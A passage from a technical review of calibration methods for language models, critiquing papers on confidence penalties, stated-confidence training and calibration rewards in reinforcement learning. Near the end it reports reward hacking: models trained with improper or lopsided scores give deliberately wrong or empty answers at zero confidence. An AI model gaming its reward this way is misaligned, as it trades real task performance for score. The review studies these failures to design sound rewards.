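Both averages are taken over the batch, the group of examples used for one update, and K is the number of classes. The class frequencies are constants, so the loss has a gradient almost everywhere. However, the loss can be zero even when every prediction is wrong. If a batch contains one cat and one dog, and the model is certain that each is the other, both classes have an average confidence of 0.5 and a frequency of 0.5. MDCA therefore depends heavily on the main loss used with it.

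Two older methods change the main loss instead of adding to it. Label smoothing moves a small share ε of the target probability from the correct class to all classes equally. With ε = 0.1 and four options, the correct option's target is 0.925, so a model that is always right learns to be 7.5 points underconfident. Focal loss multiplies each example's cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability of the correct class, which gives less weight to easy examples. It is not a proper score, because with two options, γ = 1 and a true chance of 0.7, its expected value is lowest at a confidence of about 0.62. Both methods help an overconfident model by lowering its confidence, but both can lower it too far. In tests by Hebbalaguppe and colleagues, label smoothing cut ECE from 12.5% to 2.1% for one network on the CIFAR-100 image set, but raised it from 1.6% to 8.9% for another on photographs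 of house numbers.

The penalties worked well on images. On CIFAR-100, Karandikar and colleagues report an 82% lower ECE for a 0.7% relative loss of accuracy. These figures match their second loss, S-AvUC, which rewards certainty on right answers and uncertainty on wrong ones. S-AvUC lowered ECE from 9.10% to 1.57%, and the soft-binned ECE penalty lowered it to 2.30%. Both runs also replaced cross-entropy with focal loss, which reached 4.66% by itself and so accounts for more than half of each reduction. With a different network, MDCA and focal loss together reached 0.72% on the same images. In MDCA's one test on text, a collection of newsgroup posts, adding it raised ECE with all three main losses, for example from 13.4% to 16.6% with focal loss, although a class-by-class measure of calibration improved.

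### Small batches

A penalty has to estimate calibration from one batch at a time, and small batches bias the estimate. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated and a bin holds two answers at 70% confidence. The bin's accuracy can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so the average gap between accuracy and confidence is 0.29. With 50 answers the average gap would be about 0.05. With a single answer per bin, ECE becomes the average of |q − a|, where q is the model's confidence and a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This distance is improper because its expected value is lowest at full confidence whenever an answer is more likely right than wrong. A penalty on very small batches can therefore make the model overconfident.

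Yoon and colleagues used ordinary hard-binned ECE as a penalty on CIFAR-100. ECE on test images fell from 22.4% to 14.6% with batches of 512, to 18.1% with batches of 256, and only to 21.0% with batches of 128. The jumps between bins evidently did not prevent training, though the penalty had little effect with the smallest batches.

The expected squared difference (ESD) penalty does not use bins. For each answer, it adds up a − q over all answers with equal or lower confidence, divides by the total number of answers, and squares the result. It then subtracts an estimate of the part due to sampling noise, so that its average is correct at any batch size. When BERT was trained with ESD on SNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, ECE stayed between 0.98% and 1.11% for batch sizes from 64 to 512.

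### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, the main alternative to all of these penalties, requires no change to training. It divides the finished model's logits by a single number, T, chosen on held-out data. With two options, T = 2 lowers a confidence of 90% to 75%. Accuracy stays the same because the top answer doesn't change.

Yoon and colleagues compared the two approaches and their combination. The table gives the ECE on test data in percent.

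| Model and task | Cross-entropy only | Temperature scaling | ESD penalty | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34, CIFAR-100 images | 23.8 | 5.74 | 13.6 | 4.85 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet100 images | 10.3 | 2.51 | 1.80 | 1.72 |
| BERT, SNLI sentence pairs | 4.20 | 1.04 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| RoBERTa, ANLI (harder sentence pairs) | 35.9 | 4.16 | 28.8 | 3.49 |

Where the model was badly miscalibrated, temperature scaling, which fits a single number, improved calibration far more than the penalty did. Combining the two was best in every row, but it beat temperature scaling alone by less than one point, and the penalty lowered accuracy by about one point.

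A model trained with a penalty could be harder to recalibrate afterwards, but the evidence is mixed. In the table, the penalized models ended up slightly better after scaling than the others. On CIFAR-100, however, Karandikar and colleagues found that scaling raised the ECE of the model trained with focal loss from 4.66% to 6.47%, above the 5.36% of the scaled cross-entropy model. It also raised the ECE of their soft-binned model from 2.30% to 5.16%. They usually got better results by choosing T to minimize soft-binned ECE instead of cross-entropy, which uses the penalty without changing the model itself.

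Penalties have a clearer advantage when the test data differ from the data used to choose T. On artificially corrupted CIFAR images, several models trained for calibration had lower ECE than the cross-entropy model with temperature scaling. Focal loss and MMCE did best on these images, although the newer losses had beaten them on clean ones. Low ECE on familiar data is therefore a poor guide to which penalty will work well on different data.

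### Fine-tuning after preference training

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, start from language models that preference training has made overconfident. They attribute the overconfidence to preference collapse, in which a model trained to favour one answer of each pair learns to put nearly all its probability on one option, and does the same on multiple-choice questions. They measure the model's confidence by its probabilities for the letters A to D, rescaled to sum to one.

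They divide models into two regimes, separated by the accuracy of the best model with zero ECE. Below that accuracy, in the "calibratable" regime, a model can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. Above it, in the "non-calibratable" regime, they say some calibration error must remain and developers have to trade accuracy against calibration.

The paper gives no way to locate the boundary, and the boundary is not a general mathematical limit on ECE for the top answer. A model of any accuracy could reach zero ECE without changing its answers by giving each one a confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy, as with the constant 60% in the earlier set of ten answers. The regimes are more useful as a description of fine-tuning, where training hard for accuracy tends to bring overconfidence back.

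For that case the paper adds an ECE term based on expectation-maximization (EM), a procedure that alternates between estimating unknown quantities and updating the model. The program sorts the training questions into bins by the model's confidence in its top option, then uses each bin's accuracy as the target confidence for the top option of every question in it. It divides the remaining confidence among the other options with a formula based on the model's own confidences. It then fine-tunes the model on cross-entropy plus the squared distance between the model's confidences and these targets, and repeats the cycle.

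The targets are constants during each update, so no gradient has to pass through the bins. The bins also cover the whole training set, which avoids the small-batch bias. But if the model is 90% confident on the questions in a bin and gets 80% of them right, every question in the bin receives the target 80%, including those the model got wrong. The term can correct general overconfidence, but any improvement in separating right answers from wrong ones has to come from the cross-entropy.

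The experiments used 3,000 training questions and four models with seven or eight billion parameters each. One variant, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), trains only on the answer letter and omits the ECE term because it made little difference. The other, regularized CFT (RCFT), also trains on the text of the questions and includes the ECE term with a weight of 1. The table shows ECE in percent on test questions from the same sources, with accuracy in brackets.

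| Model | After preference training | Temperature scaling | CFT, no ECE term | RCFT, with ECE term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 19.5 (62) | 11.3 (62) | 2.4 (64) | 9.0 (83) |
| Vicuna-7B | 14.2 (43) | 6.0 (43) | 3.8 (45) | 4.7 (60) |
| Olmo2-7B | 15.6 (62) | 6.7 (62) | 5.4 (66) | 9.9 (85) |
| Mistral-7B | 20.1 (63) | 8.0 (63) | 6.5 (65) | 9.8 (83) |

The paper's headline result, a fall in ECE from 14.22–20.10% to 2.39–6.51%, therefore came from the variant without a calibration penalty. Ordinary cross-entropy training on 3,000 correct answers produced the fall, much as the argument about pretrained models would suggest. RCFT had higher accuracy than CFT but also higher ECE. Its ECE was below that of temperature scaling for Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B and Vicuna-7B and above it for Olmo2-7B and Mistral-7B.

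RCFT's accuracy gain of 17 to 23 points also did not carry over to ARC-Challenge, a science exam outside the training data, where its accuracy was within about 1.5 points of CFT's. On that exam, temperature scaling had a lower ECE than CFT for two models and a much higher one for the other two. Xiao and colleagues also report class-wise ECE, which covers the probabilities of all four options. By that measure, temperature scaling beat CFT for all four models on questions from the training sources.

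In a further test, the model trained with only the ECE term moved to random guessing, with an ECE near zero but an accuracy of 25%, so the penalty cannot be used alone. Training with only the cross-entropy used in RCFT gave 90% accuracy but poor calibration.

### CATTO

Parikh and colleagues add their calibration term during preference training instead of repairing the model afterwards. The DPO loss depends on how far training has raised the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. It does not fix the level of either, so confidence can drift. CATTO adds this term for each token, with a weight of 0.1:

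L = z(1 − c) + (1 − z)c, with z = σ(p* − p′)

c is the probability of the model's top token, p* that of the reference token, and p′ that of the most likely other token. The S-shaped function σ turns the difference between p* and p′ into a number between 0 and 1, used as a proxy for the chance that the model is right. For rejected answers, 1 − z replaces z.

The term comes from the average of |c − a|, which is an upper bound on ECE. This bound is the improper distance again, so its minimum is not at calibrated confidence. Using the smooth z does not change that. If p* is 0.8 and p′ is 0.1, z is 0.67 and the loss is 0.67 − 0.34c, a straight line that is lowest at c = 1. The paper's appendix puts the minimum at c = z, but for any fixed z other than 0.5 it is at 0 or 1. The term pushes confidence up where the reference token leads and down where another token leads. That may help separate right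 from wrong predictions, but it does not push confidence toward accuracy.

The experiments used one model, Qwen3 4B, which wrote out its reasoning before giving a label. CATTO had a lower ECE than plain DPO on all five datasets, by 2.2 to 7.6 points, and accuracy changed by between −1.3 and +3.2 points. Calibration was still poor, with an ECE between 15% and 26%. CATTO's ECE was only 0.2 to 1.2 points lower than that of the next-best DPO-based method. The reported variances over five runs correspond to standard deviations of 0.9 to 2.6 points, so most of that difference could be due to chance. On ANLI, supervised fine-tuning with label smoothing had a lower ECE than CATTO (15.8% against 22.5%), but on another dataset it did far worse than every other method.

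The amount of training differed too. Plain DPO ran for six epochs (passes through the training data), while CATTO ran for two, on a sample of 500 preference pairs. If confidence drifts during preference training, a shorter run would reduce the drift even without a calibration penalty. The paper doesn't include a plain DPO run as short as CATTO's.

CATTO also had the lowest ECE of the compared methods when Parikh and colleagues trained on one exam collection and tested on the other datasets. However, some of those models were less accurate than random guessing, with accuracies of 17% on questions with four options and 30% on questions with two.

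In the strongest result, sampling eight answers and keeping the one with the highest confidence gave an accuracy of 70% to 83% with CATTO and 62% to 69% with plain DPO. This method depends on ranking answers well, so the gain is consistent with a term that pushes the confidence of right and wrong predictions apart.

Parikh and colleagues report that training on one graphics processor took 70 to 78 minutes for DPO, 76 to 135 for CATTO and 1,410 to 2,909 for RCFT. RCFT therefore took 18 to 39 times as long as DPO. These totals cover different numbers of epochs, and per epoch CATTO took three to five times as long as DPO. Parikh and colleagues also found that RCFT lowered ECE by only 0.9 to 4.1 points, compared with 6 to 11 points in the experiments by Xiao and colleagues, where the models answered with a single letter and no reasoning.

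### From tokens to free text

All of these penalties act on the probability of a class or a token. That can serve as the probability of the answer in a multiple-choice test, but not in free text, where the same answer can be worded in different ways. If a model begins its reply with "Paris" half the time and with "It's Paris" or "The capital is Paris" otherwise, it always gives the same answer, but "Paris" has a probability of only 50% as the first token. CATTO's term compares each token with one reference text, so it would count some of these harmless differences in wording as errors.

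Reasoning can cause the opposite problem. Suppose a model answers 42 in 60% of its attempts at a problem. Each time, it may give the final "42" a probability near 100% because the preceding reasoning has already stated the result. The token's probability then reflects how well the answer matches the reasoning, not how likely the reasoning is to be right.

Xiao and colleagues and Parikh and colleagues both leave free-form answers to future work. The sampling measure of Nakkiran and colleagues applies to free-form answers, but it takes 50 answers per question and a second model to group them by meaning. Neither the sampling nor the grouping is differentiable.

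## Supervised losses on confidence stated in words or numbers

If a model writes "Confidence: 80%" after its answer, the number refers to the whole answer, however the model worded it. To train the model's stated confidence, the developer samples an answer, grades it against an answer key, and applies a loss to the token that states the confidence. By then the answer and its grade are fixed, so no gradient has to pass through either. However, the grade is binary, while the model is supposed to state a probability.

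### Cross-entropy on a target number

The older solution is to compute a target percentage for each answer and fine-tune the model to write it. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, did this for arithmetic, using the model's average accuracy on a group of similar questions as the target. In one of their prompts, four of the five example answers are right, but their targets are 19%, 44%, 59% and 67%. The 19% target, for instance, is for correctly rounding 57,368 to the nearest hundred. Li and colleagues object that using a group average treats all the questions in a group as equally hard.

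Some averaging is necessary because cross-entropy treats each number as a separate label. Suppose the developer instead uses a target of 100% for every right answer and 0% for every wrong one. On questions the model gets right 70% of the time, cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives the token "100" a probability of 0.7 and "0" a probability of 0.3. Those probabilities are accurate, but under greedy decoding, which always outputs the most likely token, the model says 100% every time. Cross-entropy also ignores the distance between numbers. If the target is 60%, the loss is the same whether the model puts the remaining probability on 59% or on 5%.

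The same method works for words. *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur, 2024) uses sixteen phrases ranging from "certain" to "impossible". The ordinary meaning of the words may matter little for training. When Lin and colleagues replaced the labels "lowest" to "highest" with arbitrary first names such as "john" and "sam", the results were very slightly better. Human readers do need the ordinary meaning, but phrases such as "very good chance" have no agreed numerical value against which to measure calibration.

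### The tokenized Brier score

ConfTuner, the method of Li and colleagues, learns from right-or-wrong grades without target percentages. After the text "Confidence: ", the program reads the model's probabilities for the tokens 0 to N, where N is 100 or 9, and rescales them to sum to one. The loss is

L = Σᵢ qᵢ (a − i/N)²

where qᵢ is the probability of token i, and a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is the expected Brier loss of the earlier three-token example, with more tokens.

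Its minimum is calibrated because the Brier score is proper. If the true chance of being right is p, token i has an expected squared error of (i/N − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest for the token nearest p. The expected loss is the average of these errors weighted by the qᵢ, so it is lowest when all the weight is on that token. With p = 0.7 and percentages as tokens, the expected loss is 0.21 for "70", 0.30 for "100" and 0.70 for "0". It is 0.42 for the 70/30 mixture of "100" and "0" that cross-entropy would produce.

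One graded answer per question is enough, because training averages over all the questions that the model cannot tell apart. If the model gets 70% of those right, stating 70% confidence for each one minimizes the loss. But the proof doesn't show that training reaches this minimum, and tokens that the model almost never uses still get very small gradients.

Li and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts, with one answer per question. Training took four minutes on four GPUs. SaySelf, one of the methods they compare against, needed two hours and 100 samples for each of 90,000 questions. They tested the models on HotpotQA and on four datasets not used in training, which cover trivia, grade-school mathematics, yes-or-no reasoning and common misconceptions.

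| Model | ECE on HotpotQA | Average ECE on the other four | AUROC on HotpotQA | Average AUROC on the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 | 0.69 → 0.74 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.31 → 0.25 | 0.69 → 0.72 | 0.60 → 0.68 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.38 → 0.21 | 0.52 → 0.79 | 0.52 → 0.65 |

Both measures improved for every model, but the Qwen model was still badly overconfident on the dataset it was trained on. It got 29% of the answers right, so an ECE of 0.42 is consistent with an average confidence of about 70%. Using a proper score did not ensure calibration in this case, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome also depends on the data, the model's architecture and the optimisation.

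The loss acts only on the confidence token, but the same parameters produce the answer, so the answers changed too. Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 36.2% to 33.2%. Ministral's accuracy fell by almost six points on the yes-or-no questions and rose by more than five on the questions about misconceptions. Without an extra cross-entropy term on ordinary text, Llama sometimes left out the confidence or repeated itself. That term made calibration worse for the other two models, so they were trained without it.

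Two further experiments with Llama suggest that the loss mostly improves how the model reports information it already has. In one, the model stated its confidence before the answer instead of after it, and the average ECE over the five datasets rose from 0.108 to 0.177. The tokens of a finished answer evidently help to predict whether it is right. In the other experiment, Li and colleagues left the language model unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its internal state after the answer. The better of two versions achieved most of ConfTuner's improvement over the untrained model's stated confidence. Its average ECE was 0.131 and its AUROC was 0.656, against 0.108 and 0.674 for ConfTuner and 0.277 and 0.592 for the untrained model.

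Training on percentages also improved confidence stated in words, though with some loss in performance. The trained Llama model had an average AUROC of 0.65 when prompted for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence, compared with 0.57 for the untrained model. When the models were prompted to express uncertainty in ordinary prose and GPT-4o estimated the implied percentage, the trained model had an average ECE of 0.148, compared with 0.191 for the untrained model.

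*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) also reports a large improvement with the Brier score, but in reinforcement learning. As in RLCR, the reward is the grade minus the Brier loss. On factual questions, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers stated with more than 70% confidence fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. The trained model's Brier score was 0.166, which is better than the 0.230 it would have had if it had always stated its average accuracy of 35.8% as its confidence.

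### A preregistered failure and its rescue

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) describes a preregistered test of training on target confidence numbers, using Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model. Before training, the model stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, close to chance.

Cacioli sampled ten answers from the model for each of 2,000 training questions and turned the number of correct answers into a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli then trained the model with cross-entropy on its most common answer followed by the target. To avoid teaching wrong answers, Cacioli planned to keep only questions whose most common answer was correct. This removed 893 questions, including all 729 that the model never answered correctly. Of the 1,107 that remained, 963 had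 a target of 95%.

The training set now had almost no examples of low confidence, and the model learned to state high confidence whatever the question. AUROC fell to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the plan's decision rule, these results meant stopping.

In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with randomly shuffled targets stayed at 0.501, so the improvement came from the targets rather than from practice with the format. Accuracy fell to 49.7%, almost exactly as far as in the filtered run. That run included no questions whose most common answer was wrong, so wrong answers in the training set do not explain the loss of accuracy.

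The rescued model was still not calibrated. Out of 1,000 test questions, it stated 5% on 494 and 95% on 498. It was right on 22.3% of the first group and 77.1% of the second, giving an ECE of about 0.18. The way cross-entropy treats labels would explain this. The model had been right either never or always on 85% of the training questions, so nearly all the targets were 5% or 95%. Suppose that, among questions that look alike to the model, three quarters have the target 95%. Cross-entropy is then lowest when the model assigns a probability of about 0.75 to the answer "95%", so greedy decoding outputs "95%" every time. The tokenized Brier score would instead be lowest for a statement near 75%.

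The paper also compares the result with an AUROC of 0.999 for "self-consistency" over ten samples. This self-consistency score counts how many samples match the answer key, so it can't be computed for a question whose answer is unknown. The successful result comes from one run on one model, and Cacioli describes it as exploratory. The reason the planned run failed is better established, because it follows from the training targets. Almost none of them expressed doubt, so the model could not learn from them when to express it.

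### Confidence in the reasoning and in the final number

ConfTuner was designed for models that answer directly, and its loss does not act on any confidence a model states in its reasoning. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained Qwen3-14B with ConfTuner on trivia questions and found that about 22% of the responses stated a confidence in the reasoning. In 28.0% of these (2,279 of 8,126), it differed from the final number by more than 20 points, compared with 0.5% for the original model. In a typical case, the reasoning ended with a confidence of around 60% and the final number was 20.

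The final number is probably a better guide than the earlier text, since ConfTuner greatly improved the number's calibration. The loss seems to have corrected the number but left the earlier text mostly unchanged. A person or monitoring program that reads the reasoning to judge the answer may therefore get the uncorrected confidence.

Xi and colleagues avoid the mismatch by changing the training text. They first fit a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal state between the reasoning and the answer to estimate the chance that the answer is right. They sample responses from the model and replace every stated confidence, in the reasoning and at the end, with the probe's estimate. A second language model rejects responses whose wording no longer fits the new number, such as "definitely true" next to 35%. They then fine-tune the base version of the model on the remaining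 responses with cross-entropy, giving the final number extra weight. Among the resulting model's responses that stated a confidence in the reasoning, only 0.1% had a mismatch of more than 20 points.

The table compares this method with ConfTuner and with fine-tuning on empirical accuracy, which is the share of the model's sampled answers to a question that are correct. The last three columns show averages over three factual datasets not used in training.

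| Training of Qwen3-14B | ECE, trivia | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets | Brier score, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 | 0.468 |
| Empirical accuracy as target | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 | 0.220 |
| ConfTuner | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.815 | 0.136 |
| Probe estimate as target, same starting model as ConfTuner | 0.031 | 0.135 | 0.774 | 0.154 |
| Probe estimate as target, base model | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 | 0.147 |
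| Probe estimate averaged per question, base model | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 | 0.141 |

The best probe-trained model had the lowest ECE, but ConfTuner had the best AUROC and Brier score on the other datasets. ConfTuner also had a lower ECE on those datasets than the probe-trained model built from the same starting model. The ConfTuner figures come from a single run, while the others are averages of three. On this evidence, the probe method's clearest advantage is that the model's reasoning agrees with its final number.

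Empirical accuracy is the more accurate of the two kinds of target, so its worse results are harder to explain. Estimated from ten samples, it differed from a question's true accuracy by a root-mean-square error of 0.077, compared with 0.187 for the probe, but training on it led to an ECE twice as high on new datasets. To find out why, Xi and colleagues trained models on hybrid targets. ECE on the new datasets stayed at 0.233 when the targets kept the ranking of empirical accuracy but took their values from the probe, and fell to 0.145 when they kept the probe's ranking but took their values from empirical accuracy. Nearly all of the resulting gain in Brier score came from questions that the models almost never answered correctly.

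Xi and colleagues propose that the probe can only use what the model's internal state contains, and a model can learn to report that. Empirical accuracy also varies for reasons that the internal state does not reflect. A model can memorise this variation for the training questions but cannot predict it for new ones. Consistent with this explanation, models trained on the probe's ranking reproduced their own training targets more closely. The experiment covered only Qwen3-14B, and Xi and colleagues say that it does not prove the explanation.

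None of these targets identifies mistakes that the model makes consistently. In a multiple-choice test, every source of confidence, including the probe, still gave an average confidence between 0.65 and 0.89 on questions where the model chose the same wrong option regardless of the order of the options.

### Transfer to other kinds of questions

In both studies, the gains on new datasets came mainly from questions similar to the training questions. When Li and colleagues trained Llama on grade-school mathematics instead of HotpotQA, its ECE was lower on mathematics (0.075 against 0.128) but higher on HotpotQA (0.231 against 0.041). Xi and colleagues applied their trivia probe to competition mathematics, where the model was right 94% of the time. The probe still ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.864, but its ECE was 0.398 because its confidence scores were still scaled for trivia, on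 which the model was right 73% of the time.

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) tested transfer between domains more systematically, though it used small regression models applied to a language model's internal state, not stated confidence. One probe estimates correctness after the model has answered. A second predictor is trained to reproduce those estimates using only the state before the answer. Averaged over five open-weight models, the second predictor had an ECE of 0.133 on factual questions, compared with 0.161 for a probe trained directly on right-or-wrong labels at the same early point and 0.104 for the post-answer probe.

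The advantage over direct training usually carried over to an unseen dataset in the same domain, such as factual recall, but not between factual recall, logic and mathematics. Some combinations of domains improved and others got worse, with no stable pattern across models or amounts of training data. This counts against the idea that internal states contain one general signal of correctness that any confidence loss could use, though it doesn't prove that stated confidence would fail in the same way.

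### Composite losses

Several terms can act on the confidence token at once. Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, combine three such terms with a fourth that acts on the reasoning and the answer. They use this loss to train models on multiple-choice questions about medical images. Each question appears in four conditions: with the real image or a black one, and with the original answer options or a set in which the wrong options are replaced and the order is shuffled. The model answers ten times in each condition, and âⱼ is the share of right answers in condition j. If qᵥ is the probability of confidence token v, and ĉⱼ is the average confidence that these probabilities imply, the terms are:

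L_Brier = Σᵥ qᵥ (âⱼ − v/N)²

L_anchor = Σᵥ qᵥ (v/N − 0.5)²

L_align = [(ĉⱼ − ĉₖ) − (âⱼ − âₖ)]²

L = λ L_Brier + (1 − λ) L_anchor + α L_align + β L_KL

The Brier term is ConfTuner's loss with the single grade replaced by a measured accuracy. The anchor term pulls confidence towards 50%, because confidence collapsed to the extremes when the Brier term was used alone. The alignment term compares pairs of conditions that differ only in the image or only in the options. If replacing the image with a black one lowers accuracy by 40 points, confidence should also fall by 40 points. L_KL penalizes changes from the original model's probabilities for the reasoning and the answer.

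It follows from the formulas that adding the anchor term to the Brier term produces a sum that is no longer a proper score, because it is lowest at a confidence of λâ + (1 − λ)/2 rather than at â. For MedGemma-4B, one of the two models, the chosen λ was 0.2, so the sum is lowest at 60% confidence for an answer that is always right and at 40% for one that is always wrong.

The alignment term restores some of the range, but only between conditions. Suppose the model is always right with the real image and right a quarter of the time with a black one, regardless of the options. With the chosen α of 2, the three confidence terms together are lowest when confidence is about 84% with the real image and 21% with the black one. If the model is always right in all four conditions, there are no differences to restore, and the best confidence remains 60%.

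The results fit this calculation. On new questions from OmniMedVQA, the training dataset, MedGemma's confidence averaged 72% for right answers and 32% for wrong ones, a wide separation (AUROC 0.926). But overall confidence averaged about 64% while accuracy was 80.5%, and the ECE of 0.184 was worse than the untrained model's 0.146. The researchers had chosen the weights by AUROC, which does not change when all confidences are squeezed towards the middle.

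On two harder datasets absent from training, MedGemma's ECE was far lower than ConfTuner's (0.097 against 0.299 on PMC-VQA, and 0.184 against 0.561 on MedXpertQA). But its Brier scores on them were 0.243 and 0.257, close to the 0.250 that a model would score by always saying 50%. Much of MedGemma's improvement on unfamiliar questions therefore amounts to moving an overconfident model's stated confidence towards the middle. The second model, Qwen2-VL-7B, had a better Brier score on PMC-VQA (0.216) but a worse one on MedXpertQA (0.278). The comparison with ConfTuner also does not isolate the effect of the loss, because ConfTuner trained on different data, without the altered conditions and with only one graded answer per question.

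Senoglu and colleagues removed the alignment and KL terms one at a time:

| Model and loss | ECE, OmniMedVQA | AUROC, OmniMedVQA | Accuracy, OmniMedVQA | ECE, PMC-VQA | AUROC, PMC-VQA | Accuracy, PMC-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, all terms | 0.184 | 0.926 | 80.5% | 0.097 | 0.640 | 46.3% |
| without alignment | 0.166 | 0.736 | 71.9% | 0.154 | 0.562 | 46.5% |
| without KL | 0.141 | 0.877 | 78.5% | 0.153 | 0.704 | 31.3% |
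| Qwen2-VL, all terms | 0.136 | 0.884 | 66.0% | 0.058 | 0.703 | 49.0% |
| without alignment | 0.200 | 0.835 | 61.1% | 0.036 | 0.671 | 48.1% |
| without KL | 0.066 | 0.656 | 54.8% | 0.193 | 0.628 | 32.8% |

The alignment term improved AUROC on both of these datasets for both models, by a large margin for MedGemma and a small one for Qwen2-VL. Its effect on ECE was mixed. On MedXpertQA, AUROC was near chance with or without it. Without the KL term, accuracy on unfamiliar questions dropped, by 15 to 16 points on PMC-VQA. Qwen2-VL also broke the required format in about 22% of its responses on OmniMedVQA. The researchers scored unreadable confidences as 50%, so its calibration figures without the KL term are hard to interpret.

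According to the abstract, the ablations confirm that every component is needed, but none of them removes the anchor term. A run with λ = 1 and the other terms in place would show whether confidence collapses without the anchor, and how much of the underconfidence the anchor causes.

The alignment term resembles the causal penalty in the full weighted sum because both rely on deliberate changes to one part of the input. But the alignment term applies to the confidence instead of the answer, and it uses the model's own measured accuracy to determine the correct effect of each change. The medical loss therefore combines calibration with something close to a causal term but has no penalty for contradictions. *Unsure but Certain*, the work on diffusion language models, combines calibration with consistency. Neither work tests the three penalties together.

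## Calibration as a reward in reinforcement learning

Losses on a stated confidence, such as ConfTuner's, treat the model's answer as fixed. Reinforcement learning can train the reasoning, the answer and the confidence together, because the reward can depend on anything the model writes. But the usual reward depends only on whether the answer is right, and models trained with it tend to become overconfident.

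With this reward, as in an exam that gives no marks for a blank, guessing scores better than admitting ignorance, and a guess scores the same whatever confidence the model attaches to it. A lucky guess and a confident success then lead to the same update, as Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prospective Hindsight*. They keep the reward unchanged but ask the model to predict whether its own response will succeed, and give the response more weight in training if the prediction was wrong. On science questions, 24% of the responses that the model expected to succeed were wrong by the end of training, compared with 34% without the extra weight.

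A right-or-wrong reward ignores confidence, but that alone doesn't explain why confidence rises. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, attribute the rise to the training objective, which is the total probability of all correct responses. This objective doesn't discourage a model from putting all its probability on one correct response. They state that the best solution must do so, but their appendix shows that any mixture of correct responses scores equally well, so the reward allows this concentration without requiring it. In practice, it does seem to happen. When they trained Qwen3-8B with a right-or-wrong reward, its average confidence on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

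### RLCR

Damani and colleagues put the confidence into the reward. In RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = a − (q − a)²

A right answer given with full confidence gets a reward of 1, and a wrong one gets −1. At 50% confidence the rewards are 0.75 and −0.25, and at zero confidence both are 0.

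If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is p minus the expected Brier score, (q − p)² + p(1 − p):

E[R] = p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

The best confidence is therefore q = p, which earns p² on average. Because p² increases with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.64 on average, one with a 50% chance earns 0.25, and one that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, earns 0. The model gains nothing by giving a bad answer just because it is easy to predict that the answer is wrong.

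This depends on the weight of the penalty. With weight w, an answer given with honest confidence p has an expected reward of p − w·p(1 − p). If w is 2, that equals 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is between 0 and 0.5. On any question that hard, a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence would have a higher expected reward than an honest attempt. Any weight above 1 creates this problem for some values of p.

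Even with a weight of 1, improvement on hard questions raises the expected reward less than it would under the plain reward. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 to p², while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. The plain reward rises by 0.10 in both cases. The optimum is unaffected, but training may make slower progress on problems that the model rarely solves.

### Bounded and unbounded scores

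The Brier score is not the only proper scoring rule, but some of the others fail here. With the logarithmic score, honest confidence earns

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

An answer that is certain to be wrong earns 0 if given with zero confidence, while an answer with even odds of being right earns 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193 on average. An honest attempt therefore earns more than a deliberate error only if its chance of success is above about 65%.

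Damani and colleagues prove a general condition, which is that at every confidence level q, the penalty for a right answer must not exceed the penalty for a wrong one by more than the reward for being right. For the Brier score, the difference between the penalties is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which is never more than 1. For the logarithmic score, it is ln((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches zero. A larger reward for correctness therefore limits violations under the logarithmic score to harder questions, where confidence is lower, but cannot eliminate them.

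They tested this on a toy task in which the model sees up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and predicts the next draw. The model trained with the logarithmic score almost always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence, which resulted in zero accuracy and perfect calibration. The model trained with the Brier score got 34.4% right, with an ECE of 0.02. The prompt had explicitly said that the model could give the invalid answer if it was really unsure, so the model did not have to discover that option during training.

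The logarithmic version did not collapse on HotpotQA, where the prompt offered no such option. Its accuracy was 59.5% and its ECE was 0.07, both slightly worse than RLCR's. The proof shows what the reward favours, but a model may not find the exploit in a normal training run.

On HotpotQA, a model that had already learned to answer well began giving empty or trivial answers with zero confidence when it was trained on the Brier reward alone, without the correctness reward.

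### What RLCR achieved

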